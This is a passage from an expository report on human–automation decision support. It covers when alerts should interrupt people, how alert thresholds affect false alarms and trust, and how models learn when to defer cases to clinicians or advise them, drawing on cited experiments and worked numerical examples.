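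Every interruption involved the same task, giving a title to a short news article. People took 2.06 seconds to resume their work after an interruption at the best moment, 5.66 seconds at a random one, and 6.69 seconds at the worst. The best moment was on average only a few seconds away from the others. The study was small, and a researcher watched each screen and triggered the interruptions by hand. An automatic system would have to recognise the breaks itself. A few seconds can also be too long to wait in an emergency. A five-second delay would have used up a quarter of the Copenhagen model's lead over the dispatchers.

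How the system delivers an alert affects both how much it disrupts other tasks and how likely it is to work. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, had 12 pilots keep a cursor on target while they watched a traffic display for possible collisions. Their sensitivity (d′) in telling real conflicts from harmless traffic was 2.14 with spoken alerts and 1.37 when the display changed colour, and they controlled the cursor equally well with both. In a second experiment with a lower alert threshold, detection was almost equal, and cursor errors were 5% higher with spoken alerts, a difference that could be due to chance. In a third experiment, pilots had to remember the answers to a series of sums until a pause. They took longer to respond to alerts that came later in the series, so interrupting at a bad moment can delay the response to the alert as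 well as the original task.

A system seldom knows exactly what the person is doing, so *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) averages the harm of an interruption over the possible states of attention, weighting each state by its probability. That harm can include both the disruption and the loss of the screen space that the alert covers. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the doctor is doing routine work, where an interruption does 1 unit of harm, and a 30% chance that they are in the middle of a calculation, where it does 8. The average is 3.1 units, which puts the bar in the calm example at 0.082. With a sensor that could tell these states apart, the system could set the bar at 0.048 during routine work and 0.16 during calculations. A warning at p = 0.1 would then appear at once during routine work but wait during a calculation.

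### Four ways to time an interruption

McFarlane compared four ways of fitting interruptions into other work. With immediate interruptions, the person must respond at once. With negotiated interruptions, the system announces that something is waiting and the person chooses when to deal with it. With mediated interruptions, software decides when the person has time. Scheduled interruptions come at fixed intervals.

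Thirty-six people played a game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. They had to catch and bounce each jumper three times, and 59 people jumped in each round of four and a half minutes. During the round, 80 small matching tasks interrupted the player, hiding the game while it continued. In the negotiated version, a 0.15-second flash announced each new task, and the player pressed a key to see it. The mediated version held tasks back while many jumpers were on the screen, and the scheduled version released them every 25 seconds.

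| Goal | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Saving jumpers | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Starting and finishing matching tasks promptly | Immediate | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Completing all the matching tasks | Immediate or mediated | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Matching correctly | Any except immediate | Immediate |

McFarlane recommends negotiating interruptions unless small delays matter, in which case interruptions should be immediate. That exception covers many emergency alerts. A dispatcher who can postpone a warning about a cardiac arrest may postpone it for too long, as players did when they left matching tasks waiting. Players saved no more jumpers with the mediated version than with immediate interruption. The mediated version judged how busy they were only by counting the jumpers on the screen, so a better measure might have helped more.

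Seventeen of the 36 participants liked negotiation best, while five ranked it last. Their ratings of how well they handle interruptions did not predict their results, but they tended to play best with the method they preferred after trying all four. This is a reason to let users choose how they receive alerts that can wait a little.

In the experiments by McFarlane, Altmann and colleagues, and Iqbal and Bailey, the interruption was unrelated to the main task. An alert about the patient a doctor is already treating may be less disruptive because the doctor's attention stays on that patient. But it can also mislead the doctor about that patient, which an unrelated task is much less likely to do. The disruption measured in these experiments is a rough guide to c, and the designer still has to estimate m separately.

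### Speaking early or waiting

A system that says nothing now can collect more evidence and speak later, so Tang and colleagues compare the value of speaking now with the value of waiting and then choosing again. An alert that passes the basic rule can still be premature if waiting has the higher value.

In the calm ward, where p = 0.1, speaking now is worth 2.2 units on average. If a test result is due in ten seconds, the system could wait for it. The result has a 20% chance of raising p to 0.4, where an alert is worth 20.8 units, and an 80% chance of lowering p to 0.025, where the system would stay silent. Waiting is therefore worth 20% of 20.8, or about 4.2 units on average, so it is the better choice.

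This assumes that the later alert works as well as the earlier one. If the doctor has less time to respond and r falls to 0.3, waiting is worth only about 1.8 units and the system should speak now. The two options are equally valuable when r is about 0.36 after the delay. The designer needs to know how quickly r falls as time runs out.

Alarms for both pilots and drivers involve a trade-off between accuracy and time to react. Colcombe explains that a collision alarm that sounded just before impact could be almost perfectly accurate, but would leave the pilot little time to escape. An earlier alarm gives the pilot more time but is wrong more often, because the wind or the other pilot may change an aircraft's path. Engineers have since built this trade-off into optimised alerting logic for aircraft. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, which Colcombe summarises, distracted drivers had 80%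 fewer collisions with early warnings than with no warning. Late warnings also helped, but much less. The experiment did not measure other parts of driving, such as staying in lane, so it does not show how much the extra false alarms affected them.

The choice is harder when people decide early, as Mastrianni's trauma clinicians often did. For them, r may drop sharply once they have decided, long before the deadline, so a tentative early alert could be worth more than an accurate late one.

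### When the probabilities are unknown

The main objection to the rule is that designers rarely know p, r or m. A detector may estimate the chance of a problem, but it usually has no direct information on whether the person has already noticed. r also varies with the people and the setting. Among Mastrianni's clinicians, correct recommendations changed only 15 of 66 wrong answers, so r was about 0.23, far below the 0.6 in the worked example.

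Logs of past use can help a system estimate when its help is relevant. Horvitz designed LookOut to keep learning from such logs. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, the program stored that message as one where help would have been relevant, and it periodically updated its estimates. Because users could open the calendar themselves, LookOut could learn from cases in which it had stayed silent.

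Many advisory systems get no such feedback. Tang and colleagues warn that a system can observe how people respond to its suggestions, but not whether they needed help when it was silent. Acceptance is also a poor measure of r, because a doctor who accepts an alert may have been about to make the same change anyway. A designer who rewards acceptance will favour moments when people agree easily.

Developers can estimate p by running the system silently for a period and comparing its output with what people did, provided that someone later establishes which decisions were right. To estimate the effect of an alert, they need to show it in some cases and withhold it in similar ones, preferably at random, as in the Copenhagen trial. This is acceptable only where withholding the alert is ethical and safe.

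Designers can also measure the products in the rule without knowing each probability. The 29 corrections and 38 new errors in the 560 assessments by Rosbach's pathologists give rough estimates of 5.2% for p × r and 6.8% for (1 − p) × m. If each new error did as much harm as each correction prevented, the advice would not have been worthwhile for this purpose, even if the interruption itself did no harm. It could have been worthwhile if each correction prevented more than about 1.3 times the harm a new error caused. The counts are small, and some pathologists would have changed their estimates without advice, so these figures are only a starting point.

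Another reply is to vary the uncertain quantities and see whether the decision changes. For the calm ward, with L and H fixed, the bar moves as follows:

| Quantity varied | Range, best to worst | Bar for p |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of correcting an error, r | 0.8 to 0.3 | 0.049 to 0.125 |
| Interruption cost, c | 1 to 5 | 0.048 to 0.113 |
| Chance of misleading, m | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.040 to 0.094 |
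| All three together | best to worst | 0.017 to 0.265 |

Across these ranges, an alert is always worthwhile at p = 0.3 and never at p = 0.01. At p = 0.1, the decision depends on r and c, but varying m alone does not change it. A designer with a limited budget for such cases should therefore measure r and c first.

Horvitz observes that designers and users can set thresholds directly instead of calculating them, but that any threshold they choose implies some view of the harms and benefits. If the other numbers from the calm ward stay the same, a designer who alerts only when p is above 0.5 is treating a wrong dose as a loss of 10 units, a quarter of the harm done by misleading a doctor who was right, which few designers would agree to if asked directly.

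The rule also treats each alert as if it had no effect on later ones. A doctor who has just dismissed twenty false alerts may pay less attention to the twenty-first, which lowers r. An alert that barely passes the rule can therefore do more harm than good by making later alerts less effective.

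## Setting the alert threshold: false alarms, misses and trust

Lowering the alert threshold gives a system fewer misses and more false alarms. It also changes how people respond to the system, because they adjust to the errors they see. After many false alarms, people react to alerts late or ignore them, an effect Breznitz named "cry wolf" in 1983. If the system often misses problems, people stop assuming that all is well when there is no alert and go back to checking the raw data, which takes time from their other work. The threshold with the best error counts can therefore lead to worse performance by the person and system together than another threshold would.

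### What each kind of error does to attention

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) observed both effects in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, which recorded the eye movements of student pilots flying a simulated drone. The 39 pilots flew to targets, searched the ground for camouflaged objects, and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm for the failures and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right only 60% of the time, one with three false alarms and one miss, the other with three misses and one false alarm.

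| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Looking time spent on the gauges, quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to a failure, busy periods | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

When pilots were busy inspecting a target, those whose alarm often sounded falsely took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, then about 7 more to confirm that the failure was real. The other two alarm groups looked at the gauges within about 4 seconds. Pilots whose alarm often missed failures responded quickly when it sounded, but they watched the gauges more than pilots who had no alarm. Every group detected all the failures in quiet periods, so the harm appeared only when pilots were busy. The groups had about ten pilots each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

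A single false alarm can delay the next response. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) tested 80 drivers in a simulator with alerts to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. Each driver got three alerts, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was false held up the next emergency vehicle by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. By the third alert, when every driver had experienced one true and one false alert, the two groups' delays did not differ significantly (4.0 and 3.6 seconds).

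The effect was short-lived, but when a problem is rare, the first alert from a new system will probably be false. A designer could start with a high threshold and lower it once people have seen the system get some cases right, though Weibull's experiment did not test this.

People ignore fewer alerts if they can check them. Schuler's dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant. When few alerts were right and people could not check them, they ignored many. When they could look up the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even if looking took extra effort. They went back to ignoring alerts when their other task became harder.

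### False alarms can weaken reliance too

In theory, compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (relaxing during a silence) should be independent, because compliance should depend on how often alerts are right and reliance on how often silences are right. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*.

In the experiment, 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, which appeared for two seconds each. Half of the grids contained a 3. In some blocks, a red light (the alert) or a green light (standing in for silence) came on before the grid. For two groups of students, 90% of the red lights were right, while the green lights were right 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. For the other two groups, the rates for red and green were swapped.

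The researchers measured how much evidence a student wanted before reporting a 3, using a quantity from signal detection theory called the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher c means the student is more reluctant to report a target. Reliance was c after a green light minus c with no light, so zero meant the green light made no difference. Compliance was c with no light minus c after a red light.

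Students complied with the red lights to about the same extent whether 75% or 95% of the green lights were right. But their reliance on the green lights depended on how often the red lights were right. Students relied on the green lights when 95% of the red lights were right, but showed no measurable reliance when only 75% of the red lights were right, although 90% of the green lights were right in both groups.

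This distrust made them less accurate than they could have been. In the second half of the experiment, the groups with a 75% light of either colour had a d′ of 1.46 with the lights and 1.41 without them. If they had simply followed the lights, it would have been 1.93.

One proposed cause, from Rice and McCarley, is that people notice false alarms more than misses. People often never find out about a miss, but these students saw a light before every grid and learned after every answer whether they had been right. They may still have paid more attention to the red lights. Wiczorek and colleagues also suggest that people are more afraid of missing a target than of raising a false alarm. If so, any loss of trust would make them more cautious, and therefore more likely to disregard a green light.

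Radiologists also seem to trust a detector too little when it flags nothing. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) gave 28 radiologists the base rate of breast cancer, the hit and false-alarm rates of an imaginary detector, and its result for a mammogram that they could not see. Their estimates of the chance of cancer were on average 30 percentage points too high. Some of the detectors caught every cancer, so a negative result ruled cancer out, but the radiologists still overestimated the risk. The base rate had no significant effect on their answers. At work, radiologists see the image and don't have to name a percentage, but the findings suggest that publishing a detector's error rates will not by itself produce the right amount of trust.

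The evidence for the asymmetry is mixed. Schuler reviews an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. In Schuler's own experiments, people adjusted to the two kinds of error independently. A designer who lowers the threshold to make silence more trustworthy should therefore measure whether people actually check less when the system is silent.

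### When extra false alarms are worth having

Designers usually set low thresholds because a miss tends to do more harm than a false alarm, and Wickens and Colcombe found some support for this in a simulated cockpit. Twelve student pilots had collision alerts with a neutral threshold, and twelve others had a lower threshold that produced four false alarms for every miss. The pilots with the lower threshold were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89), and their error in a parallel task, keeping a cursor on target, was 11% lower.

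Colcombe tracked eye movements in these experiments and found that pilots divided their gaze in the same way at both thresholds, which suggests that the gain did not come from fewer misses letting them look away from the traffic display. The alert with the lower threshold was slightly more sensitive, but not by enough to account for such a large gain, and Wickens and Colcombe leave part of it unexplained. With only twelve pilots at each threshold, differences between them may have contributed.

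Sorkin and Woods (1985) had argued for fewer alerts in *Systems with Human Monitors*, a mathematical analysis of a person and an alarm monitoring the same process. As Wickens and Colcombe summarise it, the person and alarm together may do better than the person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) later found experimental support for fewer alerts in *Do we really need more stages?*, which compared several alarms while people also did a second task. People missed the fewest problems with a simple alarm with a high threshold, even though that alarm itself missed more problems than the others.

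The two positions are compatible if what matters is whether people can check the alerts. In the cockpit experiment, about 70% of the alerts were right at the lower threshold, and pilots could see the traffic for themselves. Zirk's participants could not check the alarms, so when they ignored some, they also ignored real problems. A low threshold helps as long as people can deal with nearly every alert, but after that each additional alert takes attention from the others. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about even lower thresholds and rarer events, where well under half of the alerts may be right.

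### How accurate an aid has to be

According to a common rule of thumb, an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time can be worse than no aid. The rule comes mainly from Wickens and Dixon, who in 2007 pooled 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, the share of its alerts and silences that were right. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Wickens and Colcombe cite the same analysis and an earlier experiment for a threshold of about 75%.

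Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management*, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed from harm to benefit at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of their twelve studies found any harm, and without those two there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Both came from one research group that used similar tasks. The later analysis therefore supports the idea that better aids help more, but gives little support to any particular cut-off.

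Reliability is also a poor basis for a cut-off because it depends on how many easy cases of correct silence the designer counts. When Rein and colleagues applied their 65% figure to a system that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts, the system passed if they counted every correct silence and failed if they counted none. They also cite a visual search experiment by St. John and Manes in which the aid helped people considerably, although it was right 75% of the time overall and only 23% of its alerts were right.

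It is more useful to compare the system with how well the person does alone. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort products by length with an aid designed to be either better or worse at the task than they were. Students used the better aid too little, but they also followed the worse one. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better aid but did not reduce their use of the worse one. Even a weak aid can add information, so the harm comes from giving it too much weight.

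### Graded alerts

A designer can also set two thresholds and show "no", "maybe" or "yes". The argument for these graded alerts, also called likelihood alarms, is that busy people can respond to every "yes" and skip some of the "maybes". A "maybe" that turns out to be a false alarm may also damage trust less, because people don't necessarily count it as a mistake.

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) reports that people trusted an alarm system more when it graded its alerts as strong or weak. They also did better on both the alerts and a parallel task. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) gives the response rates from the same experiment. With a simple alarm that was right 43% of the time, people responded to about 70% of alarms. With graded alerts, they responded to 99%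 of the strong ones, which were right 88% of the time, and to 31% of the weak ones, which were right 29% of the time.

Their own experiment added a third level of alert. They gave 44 students a simulated chemical plant in which 30 of 100 containers were faulty. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container after an alert, had no way to check it, and did sums at the same time. All three systems raised 68 alerts. The last two columns of this table are estimates, calculated from the share of alerts that were right at each level:

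| Levels of alert | Alerts acted on | Faulty containers repaired | Sound containers repaired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Two | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Three | 29 | 20 | 9 |

In the measured results, too, grading significantly reduced needless repairs but not the number of faulty containers that people missed. With three levels, students acted on all the strong alerts, two-thirds of the middle ones and only 1 of the 34 weakest. They were in effect using the system as a simple alarm with a higher threshold, so Zirk and colleagues later included such an alarm in their comparison. The simple alarm and the three-level system both improved people's ability to tell real problems from false alarms, but only the simple alarm reduced misses.

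Other experiments found no gain from graded alerts. Wickens and Colcombe found no general improvement from adding the "traffic traffic" alert for borderline cases, and at the neutral threshold the graded alerts made pilots' tracking worse. Colcombe reports that, at the lower threshold, pilots took 12.9 seconds to respond to a conflict after a "traffic" alert and 9.8 seconds after a simple alarm for the same conflict. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, reports similar performance with yes-or-no and graded judgements. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people combined an accurate aid's judgements (d′ of 3) with their own very inefficiently, even though the aid also gave its certainty.

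The results may differ because of how safely people could ignore the weaker alert. In the first chemical plant experiment, a weak alert was wrong 71% of the time, so ignoring it was usually correct. In the cockpit, half of the "traffic" alerts concerned real conflicts, so pilots still had to examine each one, and the milder wording only made them slower. An extra alert level is worth adding if people should respond to it differently, such as by finishing the current step before looking.

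### Choosing a threshold

If the detector gives a probability, the designer can start from the rule for a single alert, which sets the threshold at the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of a miss. The harm of a miss includes only the harm an alert would have prevented.

Many detectors give a raw score instead of a probability. The designer then needs the base rate, p, and should set the threshold at the score that is this many times as common among problem cases as among sound ones:

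(1 − p) / p × harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss

This threshold is higher when the problem is rare and lower when a miss would be very harmful. As Colcombe points out, aircraft collisions are both rare and disastrous, so the two considerations conflict.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control room checks 600 cases an hour, that 1% of them (6) are problems, and that a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. The alert threshold is then a 1/50, or 2%, probability that a case is a problem, which corresponds to a score about twice as common among problems as among sound cases. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and d′ is 2, the system will raise 57 alerts an hour.

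The next step is to compare this with the number of alerts that the operator can check. Here the operator has time for 20 an hour and, since nothing distinguishes one alert from another, checks them in no particular order:

| Alert threshold | Alerts per hour | Share that are right | Problems among the alerts | Problems the operator finds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 99 | 5% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 57 | 8% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
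| 6% | 19 | 16% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 11 | 23% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The 2% threshold is best in theory, but the operator finds twice as many problems at 6%. At 10%, the operator has spare time and finds fewer problems than at 6%. If alerts can wait, the system could keep the 2% threshold and sort the alerts by probability, so the operator checks the most likely problems first. The table also shows how much hiring more people would help. Three operators could check all 57 alerts at the 2% threshold and would find about 1.3 more problems an hour than one operator at 6%.

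The designer should first run the system silently and count the alerts it would raise in the busiest hour, because an average doesn't show the times when people start ignoring alerts. Even at 6%, five alerts in six are false, so operators need a quick way to check them. Once the system is live, the designer can measure how many alerts people check and how quickly, then adjust the figure of 20.

The base rate also needs to be measured regularly. If problems became half as common in this control room and the score threshold stayed the same, the number of alerts would hardly change, at about 18 an hour, but the share of alerts that were correct would fall from 16% to 9%.

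## Choosing which cases to leave to the person

A system that recommends a diagnosis or an action will sometimes have only a poor recommendation, and its designer has to decide when it should give none. C. K. Chow studied this choice in 1957, for character-recognition machines, and again in 1970. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, credits him with starting research on systems that abstain when their confidence is low.

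Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs d. If the system's most likely answer has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when d is less than 1 − p, so under Chow's rule the system abstains when:

p < 1 − d

If d is 0.2, the system answers only when it is at least 80% sure. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system never abstains if d is above 0.5. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. A model that is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence will answer too often.

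Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention, so it ignores how well the person who then has to decide the case is likely to do. That person may be excellent at this kind of case or no better than chance.

### Comparing the model with the person

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed price with the loss to expect if the person decides the case. They named this approach "learning to defer". In this research, the person decides the cases that the model hands over, and the model decides the rest on its own. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the fewest errors result from handing a case over whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. If the person's time has a cost, the designer subtracts it first:

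chance that the person is right − cost of handing over > chance that the model is right

Chow's rule gives the same decisions if the person is equally accurate on every kind of case. For example, if a doctor is right on 90% of cases of each kind and each handover carries a penalty of 0.05, then d is always 0.15.

Suppose instead that a model and a doctor read two kinds of X-ray. On chest X-rays, the model has a 0.70 chance of being right and the doctor 0.85, so the system should hand them over. On wrist X-rays with very faint fractures, the model has a 0.55 chance and the doctor 0.50. The model should keep these, even though it is less sure of them than of the chest X-rays. With 100 X-rays of each kind, and no cost for the doctor's time, the errors come out like this:

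| Rule | Who reads the chest X-rays | Who reads the wrist X-rays | Errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Abstain below 0.80 | Doctor | Doctor | 65 |
| Abstain below 0.60 | Model | Doctor | 80 |
| Never abstain | Model | Model | 75 |
| Compare model and doctor | Doctor | Model | 60 |

No confidence threshold can match the last row, because any threshold that sends the chest X-rays to the doctor also sends the wrist X-rays. If the doctor's time on each X-ray counts as more than 0.15 of an error, the model should keep the chest X-rays as well.

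Madras and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model learns to pass melanomas without pigment to a doctor because it detects them poorly. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the handover does harm. Madras and colleagues also point out that a doctor's errors may fall mainly on one group of patients, in which case a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

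### Training the rule

A designer usually has no list of how good each person is at each kind of case, so the system has to learn this from past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's method takes four steps:

1. Collect past cases, each with the facts that the model will see, the correct answer, and the answer that the person gave.
2. Build a classifier that scores every possible answer, and add one extra output, "defer".
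3. For each past case, adjust the classifier to raise the score of the correct answer. If the person was right, raise the score of "defer" as well.
4. On a new case, pick the output with the highest score. If that is "defer", hand the case over.

The third step minimises a loss. The classifier first converts its scores into shares that add up to 1, and the loss for each past case is:

loss = −log(share of the correct answer) − w × log(share of "defer")

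Here w is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each option's share becomes proportional to its chance of being right. For the chest X-rays, those chances are 0.70 for the likelier answer, 0.30 for the other answer and 0.85 for the doctor. Dividing each by their total gives shares of 0.38, 0.16 and 0.46, so "defer" has the largest share and the case goes to the doctor. For the wrist X-rays, the shares are 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, so the model answers the case itself.

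The doctor may have information that the model lacks, perhaps from examining the patient. The method needs only the record of whether the doctor was right, not the information itself.

A designer can also train two models separately, one to predict the answer and another to predict whether the person will get it right. This suits a hospital that has bought a finished model and can't retrain it, but the first model can't specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple model that can only separate "yes" from "no" with a straight line, working with a person who is always right on the larger of two groups of cases. On its own, the model has to fit both groups and does badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the person and specialise in the smaller one.

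The hardest part is often getting the record of human decisions. People should have given their answers without seeing the model's output, because otherwise the record partly measures the model. Someone also has to establish the correct answers. Even then, the record may contain too few cases. If a doctor got 17 of 20 past cases of some kind right, their observed accuracy is 85%, but their true accuracy could easily be 70%, which would remove the reason for handing the doctor the chest X-rays. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling many people's decisions, since people tend to make similar mistakes. This gives more data but hides individual strengths.

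When a system can defer to several experts, standard training needs every expert to answer every past case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that asks at most one expert about each training case. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert answers. The method reduces the experts' work during training, but it does not limit how many cases they handle once the system is in use.

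### A test on breast-screening records

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested deferral in screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis. Their system, CoDoC, learns to decide for each case whether to use an AI model's opinion or the clinicians'. They compared it with a British screening programme in which two readers examine each mammogram and arbitration settles disagreements. CoDoC gave 25% fewer false alarms, missed the same share of cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

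These results come from a simulation of what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen between opinions already on file, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical. The simulation assumes that clinicians would read the mammograms left to them as well as they had read the full set. But those mammograms would include proportionally fewer easy cases and probably more cancers, which could make readers more alert or tire them sooner.

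Other simulations have produced results similar to CoDoC's. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes one in which the software cleared normal mammograms, recalled women with suspicious ones, and left the rest to radiologists. The workload fell by 62.6% and false alarms by 25.1%, and the software and radiologists together found cancers about as well as radiologists alone. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière review different ways to use AI and conclude that sorting mammograms this way consistently halves the workload without harming detection. They warn that replacing the second reader with an algorithm may simply move the work to arbitration.

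In all these schemes, software decides some cases without a person. They are evidence that software can divide up the work, but they do not test whether a person decides better with advice.

### When the person decides every case

The designer of an advisory system should compare how often the person is right with and without the advice, because the model's accuracy matters only through its effect on the person.

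If the model and the doctor in the earlier example with two kinds of X-ray make their mistakes independently, then on 100 chest X-rays the model is right and the doctor wrong about 10.5 times, while the doctor is right and the model wrong about 25.5 times. If the doctor accepts 60% of correct advice that contradicts them but only 20% of wrong advice, the advice corrects 6.3 errors and causes 5.1. It therefore helps slightly, even though the doctor is more accurate than the model. If the doctor can't tell correct advice from wrong advice and accepts half of each, the advice causes 7.5 more errors than it corrects. To benefit, the doctor must accept correct advice more than about 2.4 times as often as wrong advice.

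Selective advice is useful because people accept some bad advice, and even good advice takes time to consider. If people could judge advice perfectly and instantly, the best policy would be to advise on every case, as *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) points out.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested selective advice with 1,096 people recruited online. Each participant read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each would break the terms of their release before trial. After each estimate, the system decided whether to show the participant an algorithm's estimate, which they could use to revise their own. The researchers had trained the system to make this decision using 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment, based on whether the algorithm or the person had come closer to what each defendant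 did.

One group got advice according to the learned rule, and others got it never, always or at random. A fifth group got it only when the algorithm really was closer, which a real system could not know. In this table, the average error is the distance between the final estimate and the outcome, which counts as 0% or 100%. The last two columns treat an estimate above 30% as a warning:

| When the system showed advice | Average error (percentage points) | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
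|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 44 | 53% | 36% |
| Always | 42 | 38% | 42% |
| At random | 42 | 39% | 44% |
| According to the learned rule | 38 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when the algorithm was closer | 35 | 20% | 38% |

The learned rule showed advice on 37% of cases and made the right choice about whether to show it 74% of the time. People made smaller errors with this rule than when they always saw advice. The gain was smaller on a score that penalises large errors more heavily (0.781 compared with 0.770), but still statistically significant. But people missed more of the defendants who broke their terms. A designer who needs to avoid misses should train the rule with a heavier penalty for them.

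When the algorithm's figure differed from their own, people in the learned-rule group adopted it exactly 74% of the time, compared with 31% in the group that always saw advice. Rarity may be part of the reason, since among participants who got advice at random, those who happened to get less of it followed it more closely. Constant advice also made people imitate the algorithm, which never gave an estimate of zero. People who always saw its figures almost stopped giving zero themselves, although their zeros had been more accurate than their other estimates. People in the learned-rule group kept giving zero about as often as those who had no advice.

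The participants were lay people without a deadline, and they had to give their own estimate first, which takes time. The rule was also trained to identify cases where the algorithm was better than the person. Showing the algorithm's figure in those cases may not improve the person's decision, because the person may ignore it.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, include the chance of acceptance in the rule. In their method, the expert decides first, and only advice that contradicts the expert can change anything. If an error costs 1, the system should speak when:

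chance of acceptance × (chance that the advice is right − chance that the expert is right) > cost of considering the advice

Suppose that when a system and an expert disagree on a yes-or-no question, the system is right 80% of the time, and that considering its advice carries a penalty of 0.1, where a correct answer is worth 1. Accepting the advice raises the expert's chance of being right from 20% to 80%, a gain of 0.6. An expert who accepts half of such advice gains 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, on average. This exceeds the penalty, so the system should speak. An overconfident expert who accepts only 15% of it gains 0.09, which is less than the penalty, so the system should stay silent.

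To estimate the chance of acceptance, the system needs a practice period in which it records the expert's decisions, their confidence, and which advice they accept. The formula doesn't account for experts' ability to spot wrong advice, except as far as their own confidence and the model's reflect it. For the chest X-rays, the model is right in only 29% of disagreements, so this rule would always keep it silent, although a doctor who is good at spotting wrong advice would gain a little from hearing it.

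Wolczynski and colleagues tested their method with simulated experts on data about heart disease, loans and employees leaving their jobs. In one heart disease test, the expert was right 83% of the time and the model 78%. An adviser that spoke on every case made the expert's decisions worse, even with no penalty for the effort of considering advice. The selective adviser improved the decisions, or stayed mostly silent when that penalty was high. In another test, the expert judged 90% of men and 60% of women correctly but was equally confident about both. Most patients were men, yet 65% of the patients on whom the selective adviser contradicted the expert were women.

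They also simulated a setting in which a miss was three times as bad as a false alarm. The selective adviser removed 70% of the misses, compared with 26% for the adviser that always spoke. The expert's total errors still rose by 18%, because of extra false alarms.

In one set of simulations, which resembled emergency medicine, advice was worth the expert's time only if it improved at least one decision for every two disagreements. The selective adviser mostly avoided doing harm and sometimes helped a little. However, the people were simulated and accepted advice according to a formula that the system estimated. When the researchers made that estimate less accurate, the benefits shrank, though the system still avoided most of the losses. Real experts may also change their behaviour once they know the system is selective, as self-described experts did in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention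 on Advice Acceptance*.

If several people could take a case, advice can also change who should get it. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, treat the choice of expert and the choice of information as one decision. Suppose Anna is wrong on 20% of one type of case and Ben on 15%. A laboratory result would reduce Anna's errors to 8% and Ben's to 13%, but using it adds a penalty of 0.03, where an error counts as 1. Anna with the result is the best choice, with a total expected penalty of 0.11, although Ben is better without it. The training method assumes that every expert has answered every past case without advice and can answer it again with advice. This is easy when the experts are computer models, but a doctor who has already seen a case can't judge it afresh.

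### What a deadline adds

The basic comparison treats each case separately, as if the person could take any number of them. Suppose 100 cases arrive in an hour and the person has time for 20:

| Cases | Chance the model is right | Chance the person is right | Errors avoided per case handed over |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
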